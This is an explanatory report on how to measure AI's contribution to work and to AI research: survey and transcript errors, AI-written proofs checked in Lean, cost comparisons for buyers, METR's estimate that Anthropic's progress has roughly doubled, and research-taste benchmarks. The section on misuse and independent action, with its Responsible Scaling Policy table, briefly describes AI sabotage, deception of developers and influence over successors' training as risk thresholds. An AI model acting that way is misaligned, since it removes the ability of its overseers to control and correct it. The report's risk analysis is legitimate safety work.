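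Even a correct figure for researchers' uplift would not show how much faster the company's AI improves, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion to raise that uplift to the power of 0.55, so a 2.83-fold uplift would speed up progress 1.77-fold. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace.

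### Errors that surveys and records share

A survey can establish what people believe about AI's effect and, if the same people answer it again, how their beliefs change. People can also report whether they would have done a task without AI, which no transcript shows. In a survey that METR cites, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Records can establish what people asked for, how much they produced and when, without relying on memory or on a survey's response rate, which can be as low as 2%.

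Neither surveys nor transcript studies show what the same person would have done without AI. Survey respondents have to imagine it, and in transcript studies a model estimates it. If Claude's estimates of human time were twice as long as they should be, the resulting figure would also be twice as high as it should be, even with 100,000 conversations.

Both methods also tend to overrepresent the tasks that suit AI. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, which found that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they consider hardest. A high success rate in such records is weak evidence of how well Claude would do on tasks people never gave it. In a survey, people who have found AI helpful may be more willing to answer questions about it.

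Surveys and work records also often miss work that happens out of sight. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that they followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, to have it clarified, checked or revised. That figure leaves out any checks the scientists made in the laboratory. The extra work can also fall on someone else. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and neither a code author's sense of speed nor a count of merged lines includes the reviewer's time.

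Surveys and work records share these errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic notes that these impressions are consistent with the rise in code. But if researchers had spent the month building tools nobody needed, they would have merged more code and could have felt more productive. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking only about projects people would have worked on anyway, but it still expects the true gain was somewhat smaller than reported.

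Other errors understate the benefit of AI. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers worked on one task at a time, so the trial could not measure the benefit of running several agents at once, which transcripts do show. Measuring speed also misses the benefit when AI lets someone take on a more valuable task that takes just as long.

METR suggests running the transcript method alongside a randomised trial to see whether the time savings factor predicts the measured uplift. For surveys, it recommends asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, since managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

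## Which criterion suits which decision

Whether output quality or autonomous action should count for more depends on the decision. A mathematician deciding whether to believe a proof, a manager deciding whether to pay for an AI tool, and a government that fears a model could help someone build a weapon each need different evidence.

### Crediting a discovery

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A shortcut makes the determinant of a bigger table quick to compute, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

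Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of additions and multiplications that each company proved necessary for a table with n rows and n columns:

- Anthropic: at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: at least exp(c × (log n)^(5/4))

The constant c is positive and may differ between the two proofs. A shortcut of the kind Valiant ruled out would take about n^k steps for some fixed k, or equivalently exp(k × log n). Because 4/3 and 5/4 are both greater than 1, both expressions eventually exceed n^k, however large k is. Anthropic's result is stronger for very large tables.

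Both companies also supplied their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A mathematician can therefore accept the theorem without knowing how anyone found it, which makes this the clearest case for judging output alone. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains, Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, so a person still has to confirm that nobody changed a definition or added an assumption. But that person only has to read the statement and its definitions, not all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's code.

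A correct proof can still be badly written. OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, comes with a Lean version. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The bad writing matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere, but hardly at all to someone who only needs to know whether the conjecture is true.

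Neither the theorem nor the Lean code shows how much of the work AI did. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that an internal version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean code, and that researchers helped improve the presentation. To judge how autonomous the work was, an outsider would need the model's trace and the researchers' instructions, which would show who chose the problem, whether anyone suggested an approach, and how many attempts failed.

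张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, so neither company seems to have simply copied the other. This comparison doesn't show whether experts gave either model hints. Lean also can't show that an argument is original, as the newsletter The AI Architect points out, so anyone awarding credit also has to search the earlier literature.

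Mathematicians deciding whether to accept a result need the proof, even if they have a description of how it was produced. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said on a press call that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI had not yet published the proof, so other mathematicians could not check it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on closely related problems, had already posted proofs with Lean versions, which others could check immediately.

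Mathematicians can accept a theorem without records of how it was found, and nobody demands such records from a human mathematician. But an AI company that says its system found the theorem unaided is also making a claim about what the system can do, and only the records can support that claim. It is fair to ask for them, because people will use the claim to predict how soon AI could do research without mathematicians.

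### Buying or deploying a system

A buyer pays for finished work, so output quality seems the obvious thing to judge. But a system that works alone frees employees for other tasks and can run overnight. One way to compare the two advantages is to calculate how much staff time each acceptable piece of work takes:

staff time = steering + review + (share needing repair × repair time)

Suppose the retailer can choose between two systems for its price reports. The analyst steers the assisted system and checks the product matches along the way, so the final review is short. The autonomous system needs only brief instructions, but it makes more mistakes, and the analyst has to check every price afterwards.

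| Minutes of the analyst's time per report | Assisted system | Autonomous system | Autonomous system with faster review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and steering | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Review | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Repair, at 60 minutes per faulty report | 3 (5% need it) | 18 (30% need it) | 18 (30% need it) |
| Total | 73 | 83 | 43 |

At first, the assisted system wins by ten minutes. Then the retailer writes a program that opens each source and compares its price with the one in the report, which cuts the review of an autonomous report from 60 minutes to 20. The autonomous system now wins by 30 minutes, although its reports are no better. It would still win if the program eliminated the assisted system's final review. The two systems break even when reviewing an autonomous report takes 50 minutes.

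The cost of failure can reverse the result again. Suppose a serious mistake slips past review in 4% of the autonomous reports and 1% of the assisted ones. If the analyst's time costs $60 an hour, the 30 minutes saved are worth $30 per report. If a mistake costs $1,000 on average, the additional mistakes also cost $30 per report, because they occur in 3% of reports. A retailer that stands to lose more than $1,000 from a wrong price should keep the assisted system.

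An autonomous system can be worth having even if most of its work is unacceptable. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run in which the model looked for ways to speed up one of Google's software projects, which has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 tests. Google's engineers rejected four of the model's optimizations and shipped two, one that cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40% and one that made the software load 21% faster.

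The engineers could tolerate an acceptance rate of one in three, which would look poor on a benchmark, because they lost only review time on each bad optimization and could keep the benefits of the good ones indefinitely. The same rate would be much worse for a job such as sending refunds, where nobody reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. Google published the run to promote a new model, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what a typical buyer should expect.

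Benchmarks seldom supply the numbers a buyer needs for this calculation. A quality score roughly indicates how often work will need repair, and an autonomy test roughly indicates how much steering a system needs, but review time depends on the buyer's own staff and tools. The retailer could find out by randomly assigning 40 reports to the two systems and having the analyst record the time spent on each.

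### Danger from misuse and from independent action

If a person wants to misuse an AI system, the quality of its help matters more than its independence. A model that could never build a weapon alone might still give a beginner instructions that work. If an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, however, the danger depends on what it can complete without help, because there may be no person involved who could have second thoughts or make a mistake.

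Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets different thresholds for different dangers. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes these:

| Danger | What would cross the threshold | What evaluators have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Usefulness to a person |
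| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Help that replaces one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Quality of expert help throughout a project |
| Sabotage by an AI system | Heavy reliance on the system, extensive access to sensitive assets, and a moderate ability to act independently and deceive | Autonomous action and access |
| Automated research | Replacing all of the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Autonomous action, or usefulness to the whole company |

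Help and independent action overlap somewhat, because greater autonomy also makes an agent more useful to someone misusing it. As agents take over more of the steps in a dangerous project, that person needs less skill. For the first two dangers, the laboratory trial with novices is a reason to test models with people as well as with written questions.

The threshold for sabotage depends partly on how the company uses the model, so testing the model alone is not enough. The same agent is more dangerous if it can change how its successors are trained than if it can only edit a website. A company can reduce this risk by restricting the agent's access, without making the model less capable.

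### From automating a job to doubling the pace

Company thresholds for automated AI research used to focus more on whether AI could do a researcher's job. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Evaluators can approach this test of autonomous action by giving an agent research tasks and letting it work without help. The higher level was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

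A company that relies only on a job-based threshold could miss a dangerous acceleration, because AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace a single researcher. A system that wrote all of a company's code but needed a person to choose every experiment would not cross the threshold, even if the company were progressing several times as fast.

The July 2026 policy counts either full automation of research or a doubled pace of progress. Full automation means that models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. A doubled pace means that progress is at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly, and that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

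Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two normal years of progress in one. In its example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two:

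1. If computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold improvement (81 / 3). That is three normal years of progress on algorithms in one. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the work, the work has to speed up by the square of the required acceleration, or between four and nine times.
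3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when progress is faster, so maintaining the pace requires an even larger speed-up. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But people have overestimated AI's help before, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the exponent is 0.55, as in Kwa's estimate from code volume, researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive (2^(1/0.55)) to double the pace of progress. A measured doubling of that pace is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps an individual researcher.

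### Is AI progress already twice as fast?

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

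| How METR estimated the pace | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the pace would have risen only 1.2-fold without it.

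Outsiders cannot easily check the reasons for attributing so much to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to keep it from competitors. The evidence might not settle the matter anyway, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Small differences in wording matter when an estimate is so close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

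METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's range of estimates is too wide to establish who is right, but waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

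A threshold based on pace measures how soon much stronger models could arrive, which is what the company most needs to know. But a change in pace takes months to show up in the data. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this delay by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Tests of individual models can inform that expectation. Before the release of Opus 5.5, for example, METR spent ten business days testing it on five tasks, partly to judge whether using it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research.

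Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speedup in Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

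The steady index is evidence against a faster pace, but Google's 88% figure shows only that its agents seldom worked alone. Such agents can still be very useful. An engineer who used to make two changes a day might now steer agents through ten, and a person would still be involved in every change.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by the end of November, Google DeepMind was crediting Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. The newer models may have helped more, or AI may have contributed a lot without raising the overall pace above its earlier trend.

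### Forecasting automation

A forecaster predicting when AI could take over a job needs evidence about both criteria. Employers won't replace people with a system whose work is unacceptable, and a system that needs constant steering hasn't automated the job. Time horizons are a convenient way to track the trend in autonomous action, but a run can fail because of either a bad plan or bad code. If models are improving much faster at writing code than at planning, extrapolating the combined trend could give a date that is too early for jobs that depend on judgment.

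*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates skill at designing experiments from skill at coding them. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a fixed research problem. The model under test, called the Researcher, designs an experiment. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, which the Researcher uses to design the next experiment. Since the Coder is the same for every model, a Researcher can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

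The benchmark measures how much computing power a Researcher needs to match a human expert:

compute multiplier = computing power the expert needed / computing power the model needed

If an expert needed 23 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the multiplier is 2.3. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. Of the 20 models tested, Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

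That whole interval is above 1, so the best model seems to choose experiments more efficiently than the experts did, though the size of its lead is much less certain. In Cotra's simple model of research, a company that used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently would discover better algorithms about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3), if the same advantage held throughout its research.

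The rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But when Sherburn measured the final score instead, he found no such break, and the doubling time was 14.6 months. Models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, while the best result they reach by the end has improved at the old rate. A forecast of research costs could reasonably use the faster trend, but one of when AI will make discoveries that people can't should give more weight to the slower trend.

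*CodeTaste* also separates the ability to carry out a decision from the ability to make one. It tests whether programming agents can restructure existing code as human programmers did. With detailed instructions, the agents' changes matched the human ones up to 69.6% of the time. When the agents were given only a general area to improve and had to decide what to change, the best score was 7.9%. This exaggerates their weakness in judgment, because an agent could choose a different improvement that is just as good. The results are also limited to models from early 2026.

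TasteVal leaves out the earlier decision of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers provided the answer key, discussing their disagreements before settling on their scores. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

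With so few pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than chance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat TasteVal as a general measure of research judgment. A model could plan the next experiment better than experts and still need a person to decide which question is worth the effort.
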